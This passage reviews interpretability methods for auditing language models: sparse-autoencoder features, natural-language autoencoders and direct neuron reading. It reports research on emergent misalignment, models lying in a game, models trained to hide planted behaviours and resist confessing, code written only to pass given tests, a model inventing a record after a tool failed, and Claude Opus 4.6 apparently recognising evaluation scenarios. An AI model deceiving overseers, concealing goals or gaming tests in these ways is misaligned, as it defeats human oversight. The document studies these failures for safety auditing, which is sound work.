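Goodfire also found that steering works best with small, sparse dictionaries near the middle of a model, while classification probably benefits from larger ones nearer the start or end. An auditor who uses one dictionary for both has to compromise. Steered output is also hard to score. Goodfire steered Llama 3.3 70B towards talking like a pirate and asked it about the Andromeda Galaxy. At a strength of 1.4, every factual claim in the answer was wrong, but the language model that judged coherence and pirate style still gave it a high score.

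### Persona features in GPT-4o

The best-known audit of this kind, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), used a dictionary that outsiders can't download. It concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 answers with wrong advice in a single field. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

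The team used a dictionary of 2.1 million features for the model's middle layer to find out what had changed. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on 44 prompts that might elicit bad behaviour and ranked the features by how much their average strength had increased after fine-tuning. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

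The most effective feature was number 10 in the ranking, which the team called "toxic persona". In pretraining text, it responds mostly to speech by morally questionable characters, and in chat data, to jailbreaks that ask the model to play one. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several of the other nine relate to sarcasm.

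Many of these features are active over long passages, and Wang and colleagues found no obvious connection between a feature's concept and the tokens that activate it. These features are therefore less likely to be simple word detectors than the features for "wait" or "First, I need to", although the team didn't run paraphrase tests. The toxic persona feature increased illegal suggestions but not false statements, while a sarcasm feature increased false statements. An auditor who monitors only the toxic persona feature could therefore miss a model that has become unreliable but not malicious.

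The most useful result for auditing came from mixing good and bad training data. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was bad. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active with 5% bad data, though the model still scored zero on the behavioural test. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, which scored zero on the same test but had become more deceptive in others.

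This is good evidence that a feature can reveal a problem before a standard test does. But the team had chosen the feature for its link to this kind of misalignment, and they compared it with a test of only 44 prompts. They also didn't report whether a simpler signal, such as the difference between the average activations of a misaligned and a well-behaved model, would have given the same warning.

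Wang and colleagues also repeated the ranking without the 44 prompts, using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. An auditor who didn't know what was wrong with the model could plausibly read 100 descriptions and notice these four. However, the team didn't test how well the steering step would work without a known fault to measure.

The study included a reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, but the evidence about its personas comes from its reasoning traces. The team rewarded it for wrong answers during reinforcement learning, and it also became broadly misaligned. Its traces sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or names from well-known jailbreaks, such as "AntiGPT", so anyone who read them could have found the problem without looking at activations.

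Wang and colleagues call their audit relatively straightforward because they knew the fault in advance, a language model could easily recognise it, and the fine-tuning was brief enough that the dictionary still fitted the model. They suggest that longer training might require crosscoders.

### Repeating the search with public dictionaries

In 2025, Arditi and Chen repeated the analysis on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and published their dictionaries. They fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice and found features for villains, cruelty, manipulation and sarcasm. Setting ten such features to zero in a single layer substantially reduced misaligned answers but did not eliminate them. About 0.5% of the dictionaries' training text came from datasets that cause emergent misalignment, which may have made the relevant features easier to find.

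Many of the same features also became more active after fine-tuning on good medical advice, only less so. A rise in a villain feature is therefore not enough to show that training has gone wrong. An auditor needs a comparison with harmless fine-tuning on the same subject, as these invented average strengths show:

| Feature | Original model | After good advice | After bad advice | Rise over original | Rise over good advice |
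|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical terms | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Villains | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A comparison with the original model ranks the medical feature first. The better comparison removes that feature and leaves the villain feature at the top. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) used this design on four open chat models, with Arditi and Chen's dictionaries for Llama and Qwen, Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 9B, and Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3 27B.

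The team fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and on good advice in the same fields. The bad advice led to misaligned answers in 17% to 35% of cases, and the good advice in at most 0.4%. For each field, the team listed the 200 features whose activation rose the most. Most had no apparent connection to alignment, so the team used the labels to choose about 30 candidates per model. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play had become more active in all four models, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity had weakened.

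About 20% of the candidates caused misalignment when the team strengthened them in the well-behaved models. The strongest, feature 16410 in Gemma 3 27B, responds to attempts to turn the assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" version of itself. Steering with it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Some answers included a disclaimer that their suggestions were hypothetical.

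Vetter and colleagues also tested 50 random features per model from the same lists of 200, which is a strict control because these features had also become more active. For each feature, they took the highest rate of misaligned answers it produced while no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. The averages were:

| Model | Features chosen by label | Random features from the same lists |
|---|---|---|
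| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The averages for the chosen features are low because most of those features had no effect. Even so, the comparison shows that the labels helped the team find features that matter. The size of a feature's rise did not correlate with the effect of steering it, so an auditor who reads only the ten features that rose most could miss the important ones.

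A feature that can cause misalignment isn't always the one responsible for it in a given model. In Qwen and Gemma 2, suppressing the feature that had caused the most misalignment failed to correct the fine-tuned models across the three fields. Suppressing another Gemma 2 feature, which produces megalomaniac declarations, lowered the misalignment rate to about 1%. Auditors can also look for features that have weakened. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features whose activity fell most in misaligned models and found several that restored good behaviour when strengthened.

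### Tracing a feature to training text

If harmful fine-tuning strengthens features a model already had, those features must come from earlier training. The developers of the four open models haven't published their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents from an open collection instead. The documents that most activated the harmful features were often stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power.

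The team then fine-tuned models on these documents, but this didn't reliably cause misalignment. When a language model rewrote the same content as pairs of instructions and responses, training on the pairs did cause misalignment, even in models other than the one used to select the documents. The format or the machine-written style must therefore have contributed, as well as the subject matter.

An auditor therefore can't tell from a feature's top passages which text caused the model to misbehave, only what the feature responds to. A developer who removed every villain story from the pretraining data on this evidence might lose a lot of fiction without making the model much safer.

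### Deception features in a lying game

Auditors can also skip the comparison between models and search the labels for the behaviour of interest. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried this with deception in *The Secret Agenda*. They adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads the opposing side. Each model received a made-up record of the game up to round six, when the other players demand to know its allegiance. A truthful answer would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once, but some were tested only twice, so the results don't show how often each model lies.

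The team then checked which features were active while the models were lying. In Gemma Scope, four features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, the team used Goodfire's dictionary to strengthen and suppress more than 100 features related to deception, but the model kept lying about its role. The same tool did work on topics. Suppressing features related to bananas kept the model from mentioning bananas.

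This is a serious failure of the labels, but it is weaker evidence against the dictionaries. A feature labelled "falsehoods in political speech" may respond to text about lying rather than to the act of lying. The game also makes lying part of the role, so a model may represent lying mainly as playing well. A feature whose label doesn't mention deception might have distinguished the lies from honest answers, but the team didn't look for one by comparing lies with truthful answers in the same game. If the labelled features were inactive during Llama's lies, as they were during Gemma's, there was little reason to expect suppressing them to help.

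A second experiment did search without labels. DeLeeuw and colleagues gave 149 prompts to Llama 70B in which a trader could profit from inside information, then compared the average feature strengths for answers that made the illegal trade and answers that refused. Plots of the features showed two separate groups. But the features that differed most in Goodfire's 8B dictionary concerned quantities in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. An answer that places an order contains quantities and trading terms, so the separation could reflect the text of the answers rather than anything about ethics or deception. The team describes all its findings as preliminary.

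The persona studies used labels only to choose among features that had already changed, then tested each chosen feature by steering. In the game, the labels were the starting point, so the two procedures have different chances of success even with equally good dictionaries.

### Models with planted secrets

The hardest part of auditing a model is often working out what to look for. Researchers test this skill by training a model to have a secret fault and asking someone who doesn't know the fault to find it. In an exercise at Anthropic in 2025, three of four human teams succeeded, using SAEs among other methods. Human teams can't repeat such a test once they know the answer, so Anthropic later built agents to do the auditing. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that these agents uncovered hidden goals.

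*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, covering 14 hidden behaviours that include flattery, a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and opposition to AI regulation. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, by fine-tuning on example conversations or on 40,000 invented documents describing it. Before further training, models trained on conversations admitted the behaviour when asked in about 9% of tests, and models trained on documents did so in about 51%, according to Sheshadri and colleagues' March 2026 summary. The team therefore trained the models not to confess, also in two ways. One method used only examples of good concealment, and the other, KTO, also used confessions as examples of what to avoid.

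An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was correct. The team gave the agent one extra tool at a time and ran it 16 times on each model.

The SAE tool used Goodfire's dictionary at layer 50. It ran the audited model on 50 fixed prompts and took the 50 strongest features on each token. It then used a language model to discard two things: features about syntax, and tokens whose features had no common theme. The agent received a list of the remaining feature labels.

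With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs across all 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues report that SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. The best tools asked another language model to write a varied batch of prompts and returned all the answers at once. One of these made the audited model continue plain text outside the chat format, and another forced its replies to begin with chosen words. SAEs did make a clear difference for one version that opposed AI regulation:

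| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success on all 56 models | Success on one model that opposed AI regulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 1 of 16 runs |
| SAE features | little benefit | 8 of 16 |
| Descriptions of activations in words | mixed | 14 of 16 |
| Forced openings, batch of prompts | 51.6% | 15 of 16 |
| Plain-text continuation, batch of prompts | 58.0% | 15 of 16 |

On that model, the SAE tool listed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. In a single model, a rise from one success to eight would happen by luck only about 1% of the time. The team picked this example from 56 models, but the agent's questions followed the features, so the effect is probably real. The effect could be weaker on a new behaviour, because this was one of six behaviours the team had used to tune its tools, on models with the same kind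 of training.

Finding a relevant feature doesn't guarantee a successful audit. One version of the model secretly wrote code that passed only the given tests. The SAE tool found a feature for the input and output format of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. The investigator may therefore have limited the result, and a human expert or a more capable model than Haiku 4.5 might have made better use of the same list of features.

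The tool also left out much of what a dictionary can do. The agent couldn't run the dictionary on its own prompts to check whether a feature became active in a situation it suspected, and it couldn't steer with the features. The tool ranked features by their strength in the audited model without comparing them with the original Llama, so features for ordinary assistant behaviour can crowd out those that fine-tuning changed. The persona studies avoided this problem by comparing two models. An outside auditor could do the same on AuditBench, because the original Llama, the audited models and the dictionary are all public.

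Five other tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and then on examples of concealment. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. The extra information can distract the agent from questions that would have worked.

These figures come from a corrected version of the experiment. The team found that about 11% of the KTO training pairs contained a user's message in place of the model's reply, so it fixed the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the audits. The March summary gives a slightly higher success rate for chat alone, about 37%.

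### Detecting known faults and discovering new ones

If the auditor already knows the fault and has examples of it, a linear probe may detect it as well as a dictionary does, or better. In the March 2025 tests by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, probes detected harmful requests better than even chat-adapted dictionaries did. The team had expected a classifier built from a few SAE features to be less likely than a probe to learn accidental patterns in its training data, so it tested both on new kinds of jailbreak. The linear probes performed "nearly perfectly", according to *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of notes on the work.

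This isn't surprising, because an SAE computes its features from the activation and so can't add information. It can make some of the information easier to use, but it loses whatever falls into the reconstruction error, which a probe on the activation can still use. A probe is therefore the better first choice for monitoring for a known kind of harmful request, and it also takes less compute.

A common reply is that dictionaries are for discovering unknown concepts, not for detecting known ones. An auditor needs labelled examples to train a probe, but can read through a dictionary's candidate features without them. DeepMind's experiment doesn't contradict this, because the team had chosen the concept in advance.

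The strongest support is Wang and colleagues' ranking, which used only the fine-tuning data and put persona features among the top 100 of 2.1 million. They say that SAEs also helped them make progress faster than simpler methods, but they didn't measure the difference. Vetter and colleagues' random control also indicates that labels can point to features with real effects. In a small example from AuditBench, a dictionary helped an investigator who didn't know the answer find the right question to ask about a model that opposed AI regulation. The lying game offers no support, because the team searched for a concept it already had in mind and the labels led it to the wrong features.

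Other results count against the reply. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested SAEs on finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, two tasks that are closer to discovery than DeepMind's. SAEs looked promising at first, but simple methods without a dictionary gave similar results. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say they were repeatedly misled by early gains that disappeared once they found a strong baseline, though they don't rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks. AuditBench tests discovery more directly, and the best tools there needed no access to activations.

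Vetter and colleagues also cite work that finds directions for emergent misalignment without any SAE. Such a direction has no label, so the auditor has to steer with it and read the output to learn what it does. A dictionary would have the advantage of splitting the change into parts and suggesting a name for each. To measure that advantage, researchers could give two groups of auditors the same fine-tuned models, one with a ranked list of features and the other with a single unlabelled direction and text steered by it. They could then compare the share of faults that each group names correctly in a fixed time. A third group could use written descriptions of activations, such as those from the natural-language autoencoders introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026).

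Auditors can also combine the methods. They might use a dictionary feature to form a suspicion, write examples of the suspected behaviour, and train a probe on them for routine monitoring. The same examples would let them check the feature's label.

An auditor of a reasoning model can also read its traces, and OpenAI's experiments with o3-mini suggest that this can be enough to find some faults. A fair test of dictionaries on reasoning models would therefore give the full traces to the auditors without a dictionary, and would include faults that are never mentioned in the traces.

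## Alternatives to dictionaries: text descriptions of activations, and neurons

A dictionary gives an auditor a fixed list of features, and someone has to work out what each one means. Two approaches from 2026 don't use a dictionary. Anthropic trains a language model to describe an activation in ordinary text. Goodfire, which made several of the dictionaries described above, now argues that researchers can interpret a model's own neurons.

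### How a natural-language autoencoder works

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of at most about 500 tokens. The reconstructor predicts the activation from the description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from.

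A fresh copy can't make sense of an activation in its prompt and writes nonsense. The team therefore first fine-tuned both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had to list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for each description z of an activation h:

r = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

Here ĥ(z) is the reconstructor's prediction, and h is scaled to length 1. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions at the same time. The descriptions accounted for 30% to 40% of the variance after the first stage and 60% to 80% at the end.

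This reward doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In early runs without the first stage, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while reconstruction kept improving, but the text stayed readable when the first stage was included. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, which is evidence that the descriptions don't rely on a hidden code shared by the two models.

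### Which models have a public NLA

Anthropic has natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for several Claude models, but outsiders can't get those models' activations. For open models, kitft's Hugging Face collection *NLA Models* has one NLA each for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (layer 20), Gemma 3 12B (layer 32), Gemma 3 27B (layer 41) and Llama 3.3 70B (layer 53). None of these is a reasoning model. Neuronpedia runs the NLAs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B in the browser and through an API (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders*).

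The closest thing to a public NLA for a reasoning model is *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, by the independent developer ceselder. It covers layer 42 of a model that can write a reasoning trace before its answer. The descriptions account for about 78% of the variance, but the model card reports no test of whether they are accurate. The developer doesn't know which saved version is most useful but guesses that it is one from the middle of training.

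### The auditing test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted fault. Its training text included invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that score answers during reinforcement learning. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal it. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. To succeed, it had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models, not just list the habits.

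The agent could always talk to the model. The team varied whether it also had an NLA, an SAE or a search tool for the training data. It trained the NLA and the SAE on general text without the invented documents. The percentages in the first row come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's summary of the work:

| Training data the agent could search | Without an NLA | With an NLA |
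|---|---|---|
| None | under 3% | 12% to 15% |
| Pretraining text, with the invented documents | search alone worked well | no benefit |
| All training data | worse than with pretraining text alone | better than without an NLA |

The SAE didn't reliably help in any of these settings. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias. The NLA's descriptions sometimes named the bias directly, most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn.

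The NLA's advantage over the SAE is real, but it comes from starting as a copy of the faulty model. The NLA's weights already contained the invented study, while the SAE learned only from general text. The verbalizer may partly have recalled the study instead of reading it from the activation. That would still help an auditor, who has the faulty model's weights anyway, but it makes the test less informative about how well NLAs read activations.

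The choice of layer also mattered. The team used a layer just before the middle, where earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but never the general idea of reward-model bias. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. Even with the right layer, the agent failed in at least 85% of runs without training data, and having an NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agent found.

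### Signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic put it in a simulated office where it learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him. In one transcript, its reasoning never mentioned that this might be a test, but an NLA description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

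To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and had a language model grade the 50 descriptions for test awareness. They counted a response as test-aware if at least one description was. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness in 16% of responses in a test of destructive coding, although it never mentioned a test there. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and under 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai. It exceeded 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion.

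No one can observe what the model believed, so the team checked whether the measure moved as expected in three comparisons:

- It was higher on evaluations than in real use. Of 50 internal coding sessions, it flagged two, and both were about designing evaluations.
- It rose in all six evaluations when the team steered Opus 4.6 towards a direction for being tested, and fell when they steered away from it.
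- It fell or stayed the same in all eleven evaluations after Claude rewrote the prompts to look more realistic, though several of the differences were within noise.

These checks make it unlikely that the descriptions of tests are random inventions, but they are less good at distinguishing a model's suspicion that it is being tested from its recognition of a familiar format. Some descriptions name SWE-bench, which a model could recognise from its training data without concluding anything about its own situation. Rewriting a benchmark question removes both the familiar format and the sense of being tested, and steering adds the idea of a test directly to the activations that the NLA reads.

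The percentages also depend on the counting rule. If the 50 tokens were independent, a rate of 26% per response would require only about 0.6% of individual descriptions to mention a test. In the blackmail scenario, the measure was lower than the rate of openly stated suspicion in Opus 4.6's responses, because 50 tokens sampled from a long response often missed the relevant passage. The team therefore recommends the measure for comparing conditions, not for estimating how strongly a model suspects a test.

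Other findings had firmer support. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. The team followed this lead and found training examples with a translated prompt and an untranslated reply, so the finding did not rest on the descriptions alone.

### Invented detail

NLA descriptions often contain details that aren't in the text. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give an example from a sentence saying that Jonn Hart is the stage name of the singer Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was right that the text was revealing someone's real name, but it gave the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

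In the four public NLAs, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in the descriptions. Yet a language model that saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Some of the unsupported claims may still be correct, since a true statement about what the model is planning would count as unsupported if the text doesn't mention it. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that, for Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about general topics were accurate, compared with 24% for specific quotes or numbers.

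The reward helps to explain how useful descriptions can be so unreliable. Let μ be the average of all activations that fit a description. The smallest average error the reconstructor can achieve is

2 − 2‖μ‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. With no description, μ is zero and the error is 2. The true statement "it is horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but right and left average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the verbalizer gets no reward. The statement "it is right or up" also rules out half, but lowers the error to 0.59. The reward therefore depends on whether a description groups similar activations together, which a wrong name of the right kind can do almost as well as the correct name.

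In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the same point in principle, arguing that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. An experiment by Zhang and Turner, reported in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), supports this. They began training one NLA on implausible descriptions and another on ordinary ones. After training, the two accounted for 68% and 70% of the variance. Plausible claims made up 0.7% of the first NLA's output and 7.6% of the second's, down from 21% before reinforcement learning. A good reconstruction score is therefore very weak evidence that a description is true.

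It is less clear whether more training makes NLAs produce more false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant, while Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and saw unsupported claims increase as reconstruction improved. Anthropic's researchers trust themes more than details, and give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens.

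In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to correct the fault on Qwen3-8B. For the last 50 training steps, they added a reward for claims that a language model could verify and a penalty for false ones. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, whereas applying the reward and penalty throughout training had made the descriptions vague. Neither version tests claims about the model's hidden reasoning, which no one can verify against the text.

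Their tests also give the best evidence that descriptions can add to what a reader gets from the text. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B guessed a writer's native language and a book's period more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the passage itself. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the passage alone, so an auditor with a stronger model might not need the NLA for this.

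The results were less encouraging for detecting the influence of hints, which matters for checking whether a reasoning trace is honest. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, a mark beside a wrong option, then asked a judge to tell from the description whether the hint had caused the error. None of their improvements raised the score, nor did training beyond the first 100 steps. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

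### The cost of long traces

Reinforcement learning for the Gemma 3 27B NLA took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. Using an NLA is also slow, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Galichin and colleagues' model averages about 12,000 tokens on competition problems, and describing every token of a trace that long would take about six million tokens of output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything beyond about 10,000 tokens impractical. At Neuronpedia's default limit of 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens, the job would take more than six hours.

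Bazzani and Mossing reduce the computation by averaging the activations over a window of tokens and describing the average. With windows of 64 tokens, the same trace needs 188 descriptions instead of 12,000. Averaging works for some kinds of information but not others. In one of their tests, Qwen3-8B invented a record after a software tool had failed, and wider windows made signs of the invention easier to find until the window grew longer than the invented passage. In another, a model was hiding a secret word that was detectable mainly at the start of its reply, and each increase in window width made the word harder to recover. A probe or an SAE takes so little computation per token that it can run on every token without averaging.

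### Using an NLA on a different model

An NLA doesn't avoid the reuse problem, because its two halves also learn from one model's activations at one layer. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran the four public NLAs on fine-tuned versions of their models. For each model they used 20 versions, each trained to keep a different word secret. The table shows the average change in variance explained, in percentage points:

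| Original model | Neutral prompts | Prompts about the secret word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +9.1 | +10.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +4.5 | −1.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +4.8 | −4.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −7.5 | −30.9 |

The fine-tuning was light, and three of the four NLAs still worked well after it. The Llama NLA's performance fell most on the prompts where the new behaviour appears, which are the ones an auditor cares about. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, whose developers had continued pretraining on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, the original NLA was unusable. Reasoning training probably falls between these cases, but Blasi Núñez and colleagues didn't test a reasoning model.

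Good reconstruction is also weak evidence that a description is true, both here and on the original model. If a direction has rotated, a verbalizer can describe it fluently but wrongly, whereas a dictionary feature may have zero activation. Retraining is safer but takes hundreds of GPU-hours.

The team also gave the verbalizer the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations. For most of the secret-word models, at least one description contained the word, even when the prompt was unrelated. But an NLA isn't yet the best tool for comparing two models. On three models with emergent misalignment, an auditing agent earned an average grade of 2.7 out of 5 using NLA descriptions, compared with 1.8 by questioning the models alone and 3.6 using a training-free method that combines steering with word lists.

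### Reading neurons directly

The second alternative is to interpret neurons directly, which needs no extra model. In October and November 2026, Goodfire argued that modern networks can be understood as they are, first in an essay by Cammarata, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, then in a technical companion by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. This claim contradicts the usual reason for training dictionaries, that a single neuron responds to many unrelated things.

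A neuron here is one unit inside an MLP. In the Qwen models that Goodfire studied, it multiplies two readings of the MLP's input x:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Each neuron has its own vectors g and u. The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves negative ones close to zero. If g · x is 2 and u · x is 3, the neuron's value is about 5.3. If u · x is −3 instead, the value is about −5.3. Positive and negative values push the model's output in opposite directions, so Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative "poles" separately.

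From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These figures rest on judgement, and he writes that they vary with the layer's depth, the cut-off for weak activations and what counts as "one thing". For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, but it has one job if the auditor counts only strong activations. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, he puts the share of poles that are not arbitrary mixtures nearer 97%.

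He explains the apparent mixtures as the result of neurons gradually extending from one pattern to related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last uses would think they were unrelated.

Tigges and colleagues make the claim easier to test, on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They report three main results:

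- Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.
- When they grouped a neuron's strong activations by the other neurons that drive it and use its output, most neurons had a single role or one that greatly outweighed the rest.
- Research agents wrote a description of each neuron they studied. From it, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, when the alternative was random text.

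A model can also use the descriptions to simulate a neuron token by token. Putting the simulated values back after removing the neuron repaired 73% of the damage that the method could possibly repair.

The second result needs a comparison, since a grouping method might find few roles in almost anything. Tigges and colleagues include baselines with random directions, and the count of roles is most informative when compared with them. If arbitrary mixtures of neurons also had one dominant role, a low count would not be evidence for neurons in particular. The third result uses random text as negatives, which makes the test easy. A description like "text about ships" will usually distinguish a neuron's activating passages from random text, even if the neuron responds only to the Titanic. If a neuron is active in 1% of passages, a judge that is right 95% of the time on both active and inactive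 passages would be wrong about five of every six passages it flagged as active.

In the paper, Goodfire links to a public neuron atlas, so outsiders can examine neurons beyond the examples in the text. The choice of model also matters, because the Qwen3.6 models write a reasoning trace by default and few public dictionaries cover such models.

### The dispute over 1.7% and 90%

Cammarata contrasts his 90% with a 2023 result, in which he and colleagues at OpenAI judged about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by their most generous measure. Many readers took this as a leap in understanding. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the work a solid contribution but objects that the two numbers aren't directly comparable. The earlier project used an older model, weaker tools and a different standard. Nobody has applied the old measure to Qwen3-32B or the new one to the old model, so no one can say how much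 of the change comes from the model, the tools or the standard. Mowshowitz also quotes an observer who noticed that the most excited reactions came from people outside interpretability, while researchers in the field thought the essay was "fine".

Cammarata concedes much of this in a footnote. He calls the percentage a rough pointer and says he kept it because early readers felt lost without a number. The companion paper is also more moderate than the essay's title. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated roles, and claim only that a neuron's important activations serve a few functions that a short description can cover.

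A harder objection is that an inventive reader can find a common theme in almost any set of passages. Cammarata describes a neuron that was active on "pr", on encoded web addresses and on Bengali. Decoding the addresses and translating the Bengali turned up more words with "pr". The explanation may well be right, but only a prediction about new text can distinguish it from a coincidence. The tests by Tigges and colleagues are therefore stronger evidence than the 90%.

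Work outside Goodfire supports a more limited version of the claim. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects, and that neurons gave as sparse an account as SAEs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder features are copies of single neurons. The remaining features varied between training runs, which counts against them, but they represented many interpretable concepts that no single neuron did, so researchers who read only neurons would miss those concepts.

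The narrowness of neurons both helps and complicates a safety audit. Cammarata expects "deception" to break up into many smaller parts, and thinks mapping the whole network may be easier than searching for one broad concept. Until such a map exists, an auditor has to find and combine the relevant neurons, then test the combination as carefully as they would a dictionary feature.

### Neurons after further training

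Neurons avoid half of the reuse problem. They are part of the model, so a fine-tuned version has its own neurons with the same numbering, and there is no reconstruction error from a borrowed dictionary. But the neuron descriptions are based on the behaviour of one version and may not fit another, because further training can change what a neuron responds to, what its output does, or both.

Reasoning training is likely to affect neurons in particular, because *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* located most of the relevant change in the MLPs, where the neurons are. A researcher can look for changed neurons without running any text, by comparing each neuron's g, u and output direction before and after reasoning training. Even if these match closely, the neuron's old description may no longer hold, because earlier layers may now send it different inputs. The researcher therefore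 has to repeat the detection test on the new model's own traces, using near misses instead of random text.
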